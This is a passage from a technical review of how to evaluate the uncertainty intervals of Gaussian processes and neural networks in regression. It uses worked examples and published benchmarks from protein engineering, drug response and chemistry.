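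Multiplying all the intervals by the same factor corrects their average coverage without changing their relative widths. Araz and Spannowsky (2025), in *Another Fit Bites the Dust*, compared raw and corrected intervals on an artificial curve whose noise standard deviation rises from 0.1 at x = 0 to 0.7 at x = 1. The raw Gaussian process intervals were too narrow on the noisy right-hand side. Conformal prediction with scaled errors widened them, and Araz and Spannowsky judged from the plots that the corrected intervals were wide enough there and still adapted to the input.

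The correction multiplies every width by the same number, so widths that were nearly constant before, as they are with constant noise and plenty of data, stay nearly constant. With perfect predictions and inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, a constant interval of about ±0.92 would cover 95% of outcomes overall, but practically all of them near 0 and only 81% near 1.

The correction can even reduce coverage of the hard group. In the rent example, the standard Gaussian process gave intervals of ±€286 for ordinary flats and ±€443 for large ones. These cover 97% of the ordinary flats, 86% of the large ones and 96% overall. To bring overall coverage down to 95%, conformal prediction would shrink all the intervals by about 5%, which would lower coverage of the large flats to 84%. The ranking of the flats by width would stay the same, so the correction would not help to flag hard inputs either.

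### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

According to proofs that Araz and Spannowsky cite, a method that makes no assumptions about the data can guarantee coverage at each input only with intervals too wide to be useful. They must be this wide because a finite sample leaves gaps. If only one flat in a million has a floor area within some narrow range, a sample of 1,000 flats has a 99.9% chance of containing none from that range. Suppose a second city has the same rents except within that range, where they are €10,000 higher. Samples from the two cities will almost always look alike, so any method will give a flat in that range the same interval in both. To guarantee coverage in both cities, the interval must extend €10,000 further up. The difference could just as well be €100,000 or more, so no finite interval can guarantee coverage.

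A Gaussian process can guarantee coverage at every input because its kernel makes sudden jumps in the average outcome, such as average rent, extremely unlikely. Conformal prediction makes no such assumption and guarantees coverage only on average across inputs. Applying the conformal correction to a Gaussian process adds this average guarantee, but coverage at particular inputs still depends on the model being right.

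The user can get a 95% guarantee for each of a few broad groups, such as large and ordinary flats, by calibrating each group separately. This requires more data. If only 20 of 200 calibration flats are large, the interval for large flats has to extend as far as the biggest of those 20 errors.

### Checking coverage by group and by width

Even without a guarantee, a test set can show where coverage fails. Araz and Spannowsky recommend that physicists report coverage against the main physical variables, as well as overall coverage and average width. For rents, the natural groups would be floor area, number of rooms and district. The groups should depend only on what is known before the rent is observed. If the user groups flats by their actual rent, even perfect intervals will seem to fail for the most expensive ones, because that group contains many flats whose rent happened to exceed the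 prediction.

Grouping by interval width tests the widths themselves. The user sorts the test cases from the narrowest interval to the widest, divides them into perhaps five bins, and computes the coverage and the average absolute error in each:

| Coverage | Average error from narrow to wide bins | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| About 95% in every bin | Rises in step with the width | The widths match the errors |
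| Above 95% in narrow bins, below in wide ones | Rises faster than the width | The widths point the right way but vary too little |
| Below 95% in narrow bins, above in wide ones | Rises more slowly than the width | The widths exaggerate the differences |
| Below 95% in narrow bins, above in wide ones | Stays level | The widths are unrelated to the errors |

Coverage alone cannot distinguish the last two cases, but the difference matters for flagging hard inputs. Exaggerated widths still rank the inputs correctly by difficulty, and a larger γ would reduce the exaggeration, while widths unrelated to difficulty do not help flag hard inputs at all.

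The rent example falls in the second row, with 96% coverage for ordinary flats and 84% for large ones after the correction. Bob's estimates would fail this check, since his zero-width intervals cover no patients and his five-year intervals cover 80%. Grouping his patients by age or illness would not reveal the failure, because he chooses at random which patients in each group get which interval.

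Each bin needs enough cases to measure its coverage precisely. If true coverage is 95%, the measured coverage of a bin with 50 cases has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a result of 90% would be unremarkable. With 500 cases, the standard error is about one point. Constant-width intervals can't be binned by width, so the user has to group cases by the prediction or by an input variable.

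## Measuring whether wide intervals mark large errors

To test whether width flags hard inputs, we have to compare each interval's width with the model's error on that input, because correct coverage alone does not show this. There are several ways to make the comparison, and a small example shows which intervals score well on each.

Suppose half the inputs are easy and half are hard. The model's errors are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 on easy inputs and 3 on hard ones. Correct 95% intervals extend 1.96 either way on easy inputs and 5.88 on hard ones, or 3.92 on average. A constant-width interval must extend about 4.93 either way to cover 95% of outcomes overall. It covers practically every outcome on easy inputs, but only 90% on hard ones.

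### What average coverage misses

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, show that a test of average coverage can favour the worse of two methods. In one of their simulations, they compared dropout with the bootstrap, which trains many networks on random resamples of the data. Both methods assumed constant noise, although the noise varied with the input. The bootstrap's 90% intervals covered 86% of outcomes on average and dropout's covered 83%, so a test of average coverage would favour the bootstrap. But when they measured coverage separately at each input, over many simulated data sets, the average squared gap from 90% was 0.011 for the bootstrap and 0.005 for dropout, so dropout came closer to the target at individual inputs.

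In the two-group example, this squared gap is zero for the correct intervals and 0.0025 for the constant-width ones, whose coverage is off by five percentage points in each group. Real data rarely contain enough outcomes at one input to measure this gap, so Sluijterman and colleagues suggest building a simulation from a real data set. They fit one model to the outcomes and a second to the squared errors, then generate new outcomes by treating the first as the true function and the second as the true noise variance. When they did this with Boston house prices, 80% intervals had roughly the right average coverage but were too wide or too narrow at almost every input. However, the simulated noise may not resemble the real noise.

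### Rank correlation and its ceiling

With a single set of real outcomes, a common measure is Spearman's rank correlation. The user ranks the test inputs by interval width and again by absolute error, then computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and opposite orders give −1. Doubling every width leaves the correlation unchanged. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) cites this as an advantage because it separates how informative the widths are from whether their scale is right.

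Even correct intervals score far below 1. In the two-group example, the calculation has three steps:

1. The probability that a hard input has a larger absolute error than an easy one is (2/π) × arctan(3/1) = 0.795.
2. Put the error ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. An input's expected rank is its chance of having a larger error than a randomly chosen input, which is equally likely to be easy or hard. The average rank is therefore (0.795 + 0.5)/2 = 0.648 for hard inputs and (0.205 + 0.5)/2 = 0.352 for easy ones, a difference of 0.295 before rounding.
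3. Because there are only two widths, the correlation is this difference times the standard deviation of a half-and-half split (0.5), divided by the standard deviation of the ranks (0.289). That gives 0.295 × 0.5 / 0.289 = 0.51.

The ordinary correlation between width and absolute error is also 0.51. The widths are exactly right, but each error is a single random draw, so the easy input has the larger error in about one in five pairs of an easy and a hard input. Ties also lower the rank correlation. With only two widths, it could not exceed 0.87 even if every hard input had a larger error than every easy one.

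This ceiling depends on the mix of inputs. If only one input in ten were hard, the same correct intervals would score 0.31. In the rent example, where one flat in ten is large, perfect widths would score 0.25. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) drew errors from known standard deviations and got a rank correlation of 0.55 when those standard deviations covered a wide range. When the largest was only three times the smallest, which they consider more realistic for chemical data, the correlation was 0.31.

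Modest correlations in published work therefore don't necessarily mean that wide intervals fail to mark large errors. Rasmussen and colleagues found that researchers had interpreted similar values in opposite ways: one team took correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 as evidence of a useful proxy for error, while another took 0.52 as a reason not to trust the ranking. In the two-group example, 0.52 would be about the best possible value.

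The right reference is the score of a perfect uncertainty estimate. Nobody knows that score on real data, so Rasmussen and colleagues approximate it by drawing random errors from distributions with the predicted standard deviations, computing the rank correlation between the two, and repeating this about 1,000 times. For the ionisation energies of metal compounds, one network scored 0.41 against a reference of 0.56, and another scored 0.22 against 0.27. The second score is lower, but within the chance variation of its reference. The first network greatly overestimated its largest uncertainties, which raised its reference.

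This reference is calculated as if the predicted widths were correct. If a method predicts standard deviations of 2.2 for easy inputs and 2.3 for hard ones, the order is still right, so the correlation is still 0.51, but the reference is only 0.02. A correlation far above the reference therefore suggests that the widths vary too little. The correlation also has to be reasonably high, because if the widths varied slightly and at random, it would match its reference near zero without the method flagging any hard inputs.

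Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, advise against using rank correlation at all. On artificial data with varying noise, they report a rank correlation of only 0.03 between the true noise levels and the errors. They attribute this to inputs with similar uncertainties having very different errors, but by the calculation above, that effect should reduce the correlation only to about 0.5 for their noise pattern. Another measure in the same test showed that the noise levels did rank the errors, so a mistake in computing the correlation seems more likely than a flaw in rank correlation itself.

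### The error-retention curve

An error-retention curve shows the average error on the remaining inputs as the user removes inputs in order of interval width, widest first. The curve falls if the widths are informative. In the example, removing the wider half reduces the mean squared error from 5 to 1. When a share r of the inputs remains, with r at least one half, the mean squared error is 9 − 4/r, so it is 4.56 after removing 10% of inputs and 3.67 after removing 25%. It stays at 1 after the user removes more than half, because only easy inputs are left. With constant widths, the user can only remove inputs at random, so the expected curve is flat at 5.

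The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. It is 2.23 for the correct intervals and 5 for constant widths. Removing the inputs with the largest actual errors first would reduce the area to 0.78, and researchers often use this error-ordered curve as the ideal. Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, rejects it because it assumes that the uncertainty estimate predicts the size of every individual error. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues measured the area between the actual and error-ordered curves, as a fraction of the average error. Even the true distribution scored 0.23 with varying noise and 0.59 with constant noise, because a score of zero would require predicting the noise itself.

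Pernot instead draws errors from the predicted standard deviations, as in the rank-correlation reference, and repeats this 500 times to get an average curve with a 95% band. If the actual curve is below the band, the intervals are too wide, and if it crosses the band, some widths are wrong relative to others. He recommends the root mean squared error because the average reference curve then does not depend on whether the errors are normal.

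He applied the test to a Gaussian process that predicted how impurities diffuse through materials. Its uncertainties were only slightly too large on average, but they covered a narrow range. The curve stayed flat as he removed the 10% of predictions with the widest uncertainties, and it became erratic after he had removed about 65%, so he judged the uncertainties unfit for choosing which cases to measure next.

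Iversen, Renard and Baum (2026), in *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*, rescale the area so that random removal scores 0 and the error-ordered curve scores 1. The correct intervals in the example score 0.66 on this scale, so a published score of 0.6 could be close to the best achievable.

*Shifts* (2021), a benchmark for data that differ from the training data, draws the curve differently. It keeps removed inputs in the average but counts their error as zero, as if an expert had supplied the true outcome. The example's constant-width curve then falls in a straight line from 5 to 0, so a falling curve no longer shows that the widths are informative. The area under the curve becomes 2.5 for constant widths and 1.5 for the correct intervals.

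### The most confident predictions and the largest errors

Iversen and colleagues also report the mean squared error on the 10% of predictions with the lowest uncertainty. In the example, this error is 1 for the correct intervals and 5 for a random 10% of predictions. The measure suits a user who will act on only a few predictions, such as a laboratory looking for one promising drug. It ignores how the method ranks the other 90%, so a method could score perfectly by giving the easiest 10% of inputs the narrowest intervals and assigning the other widths at random.

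Deferral depends more on the widest intervals than on the rest, so a method can be useful for it even if its uncertainties correlate poorly with error overall. Rasmussen and colleagues used distance from the training data as one network's uncertainty and got a rank correlation with error of −0.04. The very highest uncertainties still coincided with larger errors, but the ranking among the rest was close to random.

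A user who knows how large an error must be to cause harm can test directly whether wide intervals flag errors that large. *Shifts 2.0* (2022) sets a limit for acceptable errors and measures how well the uncertainty detects errors above it. With a limit of 3 in the example, flagging the half of the inputs with the widest intervals would catch 99% of the unacceptable errors, but only 32% of the flagged inputs would have one.

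### Calibration within width bins

None of these ranking measures can detect intervals that are all twice as wide as they should be. To check the scale, the user can bin the test inputs by width, as in the coverage check, and compare the mean squared error in each bin with the mean predicted variance. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* divides the gap between the two by the predicted variance and averages the result over 15 bins, so a perfect score is zero.

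The table shows the measures for four sets of intervals, with one bin for each width. The random widths keep the ratio of one to three but do not depend on which inputs are hard, and they are scaled to give 95% coverage.

| Half-widths | Coverage | Rank correlation | Squared error on the narrower half | Area under the curve | Binned calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 4.93 | 95% | Undefined | 5 (random half) | 5 | Only one bin |
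| Correct, 1.96 and 5.88 | 95% | 0.51 | 1 | 2.23 | 0 |
| Doubled, 3.92 and 11.76 | Over 99.9% | 0.51 | 1 | 2.23 | 0.75 |
| Random, 3.85 and 11.54 | 95% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.58 |

Intervals can also pass a binned calibration check without flagging hard inputs. If a method gave every input a standard deviation close to 2.24 (the square root of 5), with tiny random differences, each bin would contain a mixture of easy and hard inputs, and its mean squared error would match the predicted variance. Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, ran a similar test on 5,000 artificial cases, replacing correct uncertainties with a constant that varied randomly by about 10%. The plot of actual against predicted error showed a noticeable problem only in the two extreme bins. In *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property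 prediction*, networks that output a variance were well calibrated within bins but did poorly on measures involving unfamiliar molecules.

The number of bins can also affect whether uncertainties look calibrated. Pernot examined a Gaussian process that predicts the stability of perovskite crystals. Its smaller uncertainties looked well calibrated with 20 bins, but with 30 bins, the errors in one bin were practically zero, far smaller than predicted. The error-retention curve, which doesn't use bins, showed the same anomaly as a sudden drop to zero near its end.

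### What else can change the scores

A more accurate model can score better or worse even when the quality of its widths is unchanged. If it halves every error, the area under the curve falls to a quarter, while the rank correlation stays the same. *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) prefers rank correlation for this reason. But suppose the better model improves only on the hard inputs, reducing the standard deviation of their errors from 3 to 1.5, and its widths are again exactly right. The area falls from 2.23 to 1.19, which looks better, but the rank correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.22, which looks worse, because the inputs now differ less in difficulty.

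Pugnana, Mougan and Nielsen (2023), in *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation*, report the percentage fall in squared error after removing inputs, which makes data sets with different units comparable. This percentage does not solve this problem, because removing the half of the inputs with wider intervals now reduces the error by 38% instead of 80%. It helps to report the squared error on all inputs and on the retained inputs alongside any summary score.

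The choice of test inputs can matter just as much. Rasmussen and colleagues trained a network on inputs between −4 and 4. Its rank correlation was 0.05 on test inputs from the same range and 0.65 when the test range extended from −6 to 6. Scores from different test sets are therefore not directly comparable.

Interval width may also just increase with the prediction. Expensive flats tend to have larger errors in euros, so removing the highest predicted rents first can produce a falling error curve without any uncertainty estimate. If every hard input in the example had a higher prediction than every easy one, a constant-width network could match the correct intervals by ranking inputs by their predictions. A fair comparison should include this ranking as a baseline, or test whether width still ranks the errors among inputs with similar predictions. Iversen and colleagues tested a related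 explanation, that their method was only excluding predictions far from the average, and found that it did not account for the improvement.

Small test sets make all these measures noisy, especially the end of the retention curve. With 200 test inputs, the most confident 10% are only 20 cases. In the example, their mean squared error will usually fall between 0.5 and 1.7, although its expected value is 1. With 100 inputs, the rank correlation will usually fall between about −0.2 and 0.2 even if width and error are unrelated. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues found that their measures stabilized beyond roughly 1,000 test cases. With fewer, a user comparing two methods can randomly resample the test inputs many times, score both methods each time, and see how often their ranking changes.

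## What direct comparisons have found

Few studies have run Gaussian processes and neural networks on the same data and scored the uncertainty estimates of both. Most come from biology and chemistry. The broadest, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering* (Greenman, Amini and Yang, 2025), tested seven methods on three protein data sets, split into training and test data in eight ways.

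### Seven methods on three protein data sets

Protein engineers change amino acids in a protein and measure whether a property such as stability improves. A model that predicts the property from the amino acid sequence can suggest which changes to try.

| Data set | Property | Measurements | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB1 | Binding of a bacterial protein to antibodies | 8,733 | Random; three, two or one mutation against the rest |
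| AAV | Stability of a virus's outer shell | 284,009 | Random; seven mutations against the rest; random mutants against designed ones |
| Meltome | Heat stability of proteins from 13 species | 27,951 | Random |

In a random split, the test proteins resemble the training proteins. The other splits imitate how laboratories collect data, for example by training on variants with few mutations and testing on variants with more.

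The Gaussian process had constant noise and a rational quadratic kernel, which blends squared exponential kernels of many length scales. The second method was Bayesian ridge regression, a linear model with a probability distribution over its weights. The other five methods built on the same convolutional network, a type suited to sequences. They were dropout, an ensemble of five networks, a network with an added variance output, a network that samples the weights of its last layer, and an evidential network. An evidential network outputs four numbers describing a distribution over both the mean and the variance, and its training loss penalises confident errors.

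The Gaussian process needed too much memory for any of the AAV splits. The comparison included it on five of the eight splits when the input was an embedding (a list of 1,280 numbers from a language model trained on proteins), and on four when the input was the amino acid at each position.

No method was consistently best. The Gaussian process and the linear model matched or beat the networks on many splits in accuracy, measured by the rank correlation between predicted and true values. They were also often better calibrated, with a smaller miscalibration area (the average gap between stated and actual coverage over all levels from 0% to 100%). The ensemble was often among the most accurate networks but also among the worst calibrated.

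Few methods combined good coverage with narrow intervals. The evidential network and the linear model often had high coverage but wide intervals, while the network with sampled last-layer weights often had narrow intervals but low coverage. The network that outputs a variance often fell in between on both measures. Greenman and colleagues describe no such pattern for the Gaussian process.

The Gaussian process did not have the highest rank correlation between uncertainty and absolute error, the measure that matters most for flagging hard inputs. On most splits with little or moderate shift, the variance output and the evidential network ranked errors best. On the hardest splits, most methods had correlations near zero, and the variance output did poorly. Some correlations in the benchmark were negative.

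The ensemble was probably poorly calibrated because Greenman and colleagues used only the standard deviation of its members' predictions as the uncertainty, with no noise term. They also left out noise for dropout and the sampled last layer. The turbine ensemble with 35% coverage almost certainly omitted it too. A network that outputs a variance does include noise, so its results are a fairer test of what networks can do.

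A method's uncertainty scores were also a poor guide to how useful its uncertainty was for choosing experiments. Greenman and colleagues simulated a search for the 100 best sequences in each data set, using the Gaussian process, the ensemble and the evidential network. Strategies that used uncertainty almost always beat random choice but never beat picking the sequences with the highest predictions. Searching for good proteins is a different task from finding large errors, so this result does not settle whether uncertainty helps with deferral.

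### How much the calibration gap matters

Parkinson and Wang (2023), in *Linear-scaling kernels for protein sequences and small molecules outperform deep learning*, report a larger calibration advantage on five of the same protein benchmarks. Their software, xGPR, approximates a Gaussian process by Bayesian linear regression on thousands of random features of the input. They compared its miscalibration area with the best that Greenman and colleagues had reported for each neural method. xGPR's area was below 0.15 on all five benchmarks, three to ten times smaller than the best neural method's. The networks' areas were often 0.3 or more.

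A short calculation shows what these numbers mean. Suppose that errors are normal and that a model multiplies every correct standard deviation by the same factor c. The miscalibration area is then

| (2/π) × arctan(c) − ½ |

An area of 0.3 means the intervals are about a third or about three times the correct width, while an area of 0.15 means they are 61% or 163% of the correct width. Someone using the raw intervals would notice either error, but the networks' error is much worse.

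But rescaling with a held-out calibration set can correct this kind of fault for any model without changing the order of the widths. Parkinson and Wang compared the raw output of each method and did not score how well the uncertainties ranked errors. Their result is a good reason to prefer xGPR when no data can be spared for calibration, but it is weak evidence about which inputs get the wide intervals.

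### Networks with a Gaussian process as the last layer

Deep kernel learning puts a Gaussian process on top of features that a network learns. In *Deciphering key factors of active learning performance in biomolecular design*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) compared it with an ensemble of five networks and with dropout. They used 14 data sets, ten on regulatory DNA, which controls how active a gene is, and four on sets of mutants that differ at only 4 to 15 positions. From each data set they drew 3,000 random sequences for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

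Deep kernel learning had the smallest miscalibration area on several DNA data sets, especially those from human cells, but its area was much larger than the other methods' on the mutant data sets. The ensemble had the lowest average area in both groups. The pattern was the same with an ensemble of three or ten networks, or with a convolutional network.

Deep kernel learning scored best on most data sets on a second measure, which compares predicted uncertainty with actual error within bins. But on several DNA data sets where it scored best, its predictions were the least accurate of the three methods. The ensemble was among the most accurate on 12 of the 14 data sets. A model can score well on this measure without being accurate, for example by predicting the average rent for every flat and giving the standard deviation of all rents as its uncertainty.

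Zhi and colleagues did not test a plain Gaussian process, which they consider largely inapplicable to such complex data. The dataset was small enough to use one, since the covariance matrix for 3,000 training sequences has nine million entries and takes up only 72 megabytes. Their results show that adding a Gaussian process layer to a network does not reliably improve its uncertainty estimates, but they do not show how a Gaussian process with a kernel designed for sequences would have performed.

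Parkinson, Hard and colleagues (2025), in *RESP2*, tested both a Gaussian process and a hybrid while developing a system for designing antibodies. Their first test used simulated binding between antibodies and 13 target molecules, with 500,000 antibody sequences per target, split 80% for training and 20% for testing. They compared xGPR, the Gaussian process, with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights. On average, xGPR's R² for binding was 0.39 higher (95% confidence interval ±0.15), and its miscalibration area was 0.23 lower (±0.07).

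An accuracy gap of that size with 400,000 training examples suggests that the network was a weak baseline. The second test supports this. It used laboratory data on how strongly antibody variants bind to ten versions of the coronavirus spike protein, again with a random 80/20 split. This time the competing models included a ten-layer convolutional network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer.

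The hybrid and xGPR had similar squared errors, but the hybrid had a lower absolute error. xGPR was only slightly better calibrated than the hybrid and the older Bayesian network. Most of the advantage seen in the simulation had disappeared, partly because the network was stronger and partly because the data were different. The largest remaining difference was in computing time. xGPR took about a minute to fit and at most two hours to tune, whereas the hybrid took several hours to train and a week to tune.

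### How well neural intervals rank errors

The best evidence that neural network intervals of varying width can flag hard inputs comes from a study that did not include a Gaussian process. Iversen and colleagues predicted how sensitive cancer cells are to drugs, using 292,165 measurements on 924 cell lines and 367 drugs. A cell line is a population of cells grown in the laboratory from one tumour. They tested every model by five-fold cross-validation, on cell lines absent from its training data.

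Ranking skill in the table is the rescaled area under the error-retention curve, from 0 (random) to 1 (error-ordered).

| Model | Squared error, all predictions | Squared error, most confident 10% | Ranking skill | Miscalibration area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten networks with variance outputs | 0.235 | 0.084 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| One network with a variance output | 0.237 | 0.077 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
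| Evidential network | 0.255 | 0.089 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Quantile network | 0.250 | 0.108 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Random forest | 0.220 | 0.105 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Dropout | 0.255 | 0.192 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Bayesian ridge regression | 0.613 | 0.597 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

A skill of 0.52 is fairly good, given that even perfect widths scored only 0.66 in the two-group example. The ensemble's squared error was 64% lower on the most confident tenth of its predictions than on all of them. The two variance-output models were also the best calibrated, so they did not trade calibration for ranking. The ensemble again ranked errors best on a second collection of drug tests, with 180,490 measurements.

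Here too, higher accuracy did not always come with better ranking skill. The random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and uses their disagreement as its measure of uncertainty, had the lowest squared error but clearly lower ranking skill. Dropout and the quantile network were almost equally accurate overall, but on the 10% of predictions each was most confident about, dropout's error was nearly twice the quantile network's. Tree disagreement and dropout measure only model uncertainty, whereas the quantile network and the variance outputs respond to noise. This suggests that much of the difficulty in these data comes from noise or from information missing from the inputs.

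Bayesian ridge regression is the closest model in the table to a Gaussian process. It is mathematically a Gaussian process with a linear kernel and constant noise, so its interval widths vary only with model uncertainty. These widths carried almost no information about the errors. This result does not show how a good Gaussian process would likely score, because the linear kernel fits these data badly and gave more than twice the squared error of any other model.

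### Small data sets favour the Gaussian process, with weak competition

Gaussian processes tend to predict well when there are only a few hundred examples. Griffiths, Greenfield and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Discovery of Molecular Photoswitches with Multioutput Gaussian Processes*, studied 405 molecules that change shape under light. They predicted four wavelengths at which the molecules absorb light, with between 93 and 392 known values for each. For the wavelength with the most data, they report these typical errors over 20 random splits:

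| Model | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process trained on all four wavelengths together | 20.4 nm |
| Gaussian process trained on this wavelength alone | 20.9 nm |
| Best neural network, which treats the molecule as a graph | 22.0 nm |
| Random forest | 23.4 nm |
| Bayesian neural network | 26.7 nm |

The lead over the best network is small compared with the uncertainty in each figure, which is about 0.7 or 0.8 nm, and Griffiths and colleagues did not tune the Bayesian network extensively. A random forest did best on one of the other wavelengths.

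They also tested whether the Gaussian process's predictive variance indicated how large its errors were. Over 200 random splits, they ranked the test molecules by variance and computed the average error at each level of confidence. Larger variances went with larger errors for all four wavelengths. The model assumes constant noise and its kernel compares molecules by the chemical fragments they share, so similarity to the training molecules was enough to separate easier from harder predictions.

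Griffiths and colleagues drew no such curve for a neural network, although the Bayesian network could have supplied the uncertainties. The curves therefore show that the Gaussian process's variance is informative about error, but they don't show whether it is more informative than a network's would be. The 200 splits also reuse the same few hundred molecules, so averaging over them makes the results more stable but doesn't show that they would hold for other kinds of molecule.

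*Combining human cell line transcriptome analysis and Bayesian inference* (Gardiner, Carrieri and colleagues, 2019) compared a Gaussian process with other models, none of them a neural network, at predicting a marker of kidney damage in rats. The study was small, with 429 chemical compounds, 20% of which were kept for testing. Its design favoured the Gaussian process on uncertainty, because none of the competing models provided uncertainties. The best competitor, a method based on decision trees, had a root mean squared error of 2.15, compared with 2.42 for the Gaussian process.

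Gardiner and colleagues nevertheless ranked the Gaussian process first, partly based on its error weighted by its own uncertainty, which was 1.53. They did not compute this weighted error for the competitors. The Gaussian process's average standard deviation was only 0.47, about a fifth of its typical error. If the errors were normally distributed with the same spread, 95% intervals based on that standard deviation would contain only about 30% of outcomes. The low uncertainty was a sign of overconfidence here, which the weighted error did not reveal.

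Exact Gaussian processes can run out of memory on large data sets, but approximations can handle them. With eight gigabytes of graphics memory, Parkinson and Wang could not fit an exact Gaussian process to about 21,000 examples. Their approximation fitted more than 400,000 in under seven minutes, including tuning. However, if the model assumes constant noise, its interval widths still become more uniform as examples become denser, which makes them less useful for ranking inputs by difficulty.

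### The input representation can matter more than the model

A Gaussian process depends on how its kernel measures similarity, and recent protein models often base that measure on neural networks. *Kermut*, presented by Groth, Kerrn and colleagues at a 2024 conference, uses a kernel that adds together two measures of similarity. One compares the embeddings of whole proteins. The other compares mutation sites, and treats two mutations as similar if they are close together in the folded protein, have similar surroundings, and are rated about equally plausible there by a pretrained network.

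On ProteinGym, a collection of more than 200 protein data sets, Groth and colleagues report an average rank correlation between predictions and measurements of 0.662 for their Gaussian process, compared with 0.613 for the best neural model they tested. The scores were closer on random splits, at 0.744 and 0.730, and most of the advantage came from two harder kinds of split. Their Gaussian process used a well-designed kernel on top of pretrained networks, so the comparison doesn't show how a Gaussian process would do without them.

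The intervals improved less than the predictions. Groth and colleagues found good calibration overall, but describe the calibration of individual uncertainties as still challenging.

Greenman and colleagues found that replacing the plain encoding of amino acids with embeddings, a richer representation, improved prediction in only 21 of 51 comparisons between matching models, and the ranking of errors in 29 of 51. Embeddings often helped prediction considerably on splits with a large shift, while the plain encoding did slightly better on easier ones. They found no clear relation between the amount of shift and the effect of embeddings on the ranking of errors. Parkinson and Wang had more success with embeddings on data sets that mix many families of proteins, such as those on heat stability. With the plain encoding, their approximate Gaussian process beat a convolutional network on eight of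 11 benchmarks and tied on one.

In an early example of combining the two kinds of model, Hie, Bryson and Berger (2020) searched for molecules that bind to kinases, a family of enzymes. Groth and colleagues report that they used a Gaussian process to model the residuals of a neural network and to guide the choice of simulated experiments. For fluorescent proteins, Parkinson and Wang report that they trained an exact Gaussian process on 1,115 proteins with a single mutation and scored the others by adding the uncertainty to the prediction. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with measured brightness, and xGPR achieved 0.80 in the same test. Because the score combines prediction and uncertainty, the correlation does not show whether the uncertain proteins had larger errors.

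### Uneven noise favours networks that learn it

An early comparison shows the effect of noise. *Point-wise Confidence Interval Estimation by Neural Networks* (Lowe and Zapart, 1998) compared three methods for replacing the tables that car engines use to set the mixture of air and fuel. The first was a Gaussian process, and the second was a small network with an extra set of outputs trained to predict the squared errors of its main outputs. The third gave the network error bars based on uncertainty about its weights, assuming constant noise.

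Lowe and Zapart first tested the methods on a simulated sine wave with strong noise over half of its range and none elsewhere. All three methods followed the curve well. The Gaussian process's error bars were unrealistically small in the noisy half, while the error-predicting network's were wide there and narrow elsewhere. The Gaussian process's error bars may have been too small partly because the formula used for its variance shows no separate noise term. But a constant noise term would have widened them everywhere, including where there was no noise.

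The engine data consisted of 256 settings on a regular grid of 16 loads by 16 speeds. The Gaussian process gave almost uniform error bars, as it must on a regular grid except near the edges. The second network gave wider error bars where the mixture changes rapidly, which Lowe and Zapart considered the harder regions. They judged this from plots and did not compare the error bars with errors on held-out settings. They preferred the network, partly because it needed the least computation, which matters for an engine controller with 256 kilobytes of memory.

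The drug data show a modern version of the same contrast. The predicted uncertainty of Iversen and colleagues' ensemble was highest, on average, for leukaemia and lymphoma cells, although these were common in the training data. It was relatively low for drugs that act on hormones, although these were rare, possibly because a few genes largely determine how cells respond to them. Interval widths based only on the scarcity of similar examples would tend to be too narrow for the first group and too wide for the second.

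The simulations with varying noise suggest that a Gaussian process that learns how noise changes with the input might handle such data much better, but none of the comparisons described here included one. Unlike the Gaussian processes they were compared with, the networks with variance outputs could adapt to uneven noise, so some of their advantage in ranking errors may come from how they model noise rather than from being neural networks.

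### The missing constant-width baseline

None of these studies gave a neural network constant-width intervals, so none directly tested whether a Gaussian process flags hard inputs better than such a network. Papadopoulos compared varying widths with nearly constant ones, but used a Gaussian process for both. Kivaranovic and colleagues made their comparison using only neural networks.

The missing result is easy to predict because any method with informative widths will beat constant widths, which have an expected ranking skill of 0. The photoswitch curves suggest that a Gaussian process would do so on those molecules. On the drug data, a single network with a variance output has a ranking skill of 0.51. A Gaussian process would have to exceed that to improve the ranking, and none of these studies measured whether it can.

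The protein benchmark comes closest to answering the question because it measured how well each kind of model's uncertainty ranks its errors. When the test data were similar to the training data or moderately different from them, the adaptive networks usually ranked errors better than the Gaussian process. This evidence is limited because the Gaussian process was tested on only some of the splits and had constant noise. Still, it shows that a Gaussian process's advantage over constant-width intervals can disappear, or even reverse, when the network's intervals also vary in width.

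The Gaussian process has other advantages that do not depend on the missing baseline. It can predict more accurately from a few hundred examples or with a well-chosen kernel, and xGPR was much quicker to tune than a large network. Its better raw calibration matters less when there are data for rescaling the intervals. For a team that already has a neural network, adding a variance output is a much smaller change than replacing the model, and it need not reduce accuracy. In the drug study, the network with a variance output had a squared error of 0.237, compared with 0.255 for the dropout network, which was trained on squared error alone.

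## Unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

The main argument for using a Gaussian process on unfamiliar inputs is that its variance grows there. But this growth is bounded and depends on how the kernel measures distance.

### Far from the data, the interval returns to the prior

As an input moves away from the training data, its kernel values with the training inputs shrink towards zero. The posterior variance then rises to the prior variance s² and stops. The same kernel values weight the observed outcomes in the prediction, so the posterior mean returns to the prior mean, which is usually the average training outcome. In the example with training points at 0 and 1, the 95% half-width is 1.97 at both x = 4 and x = 100.

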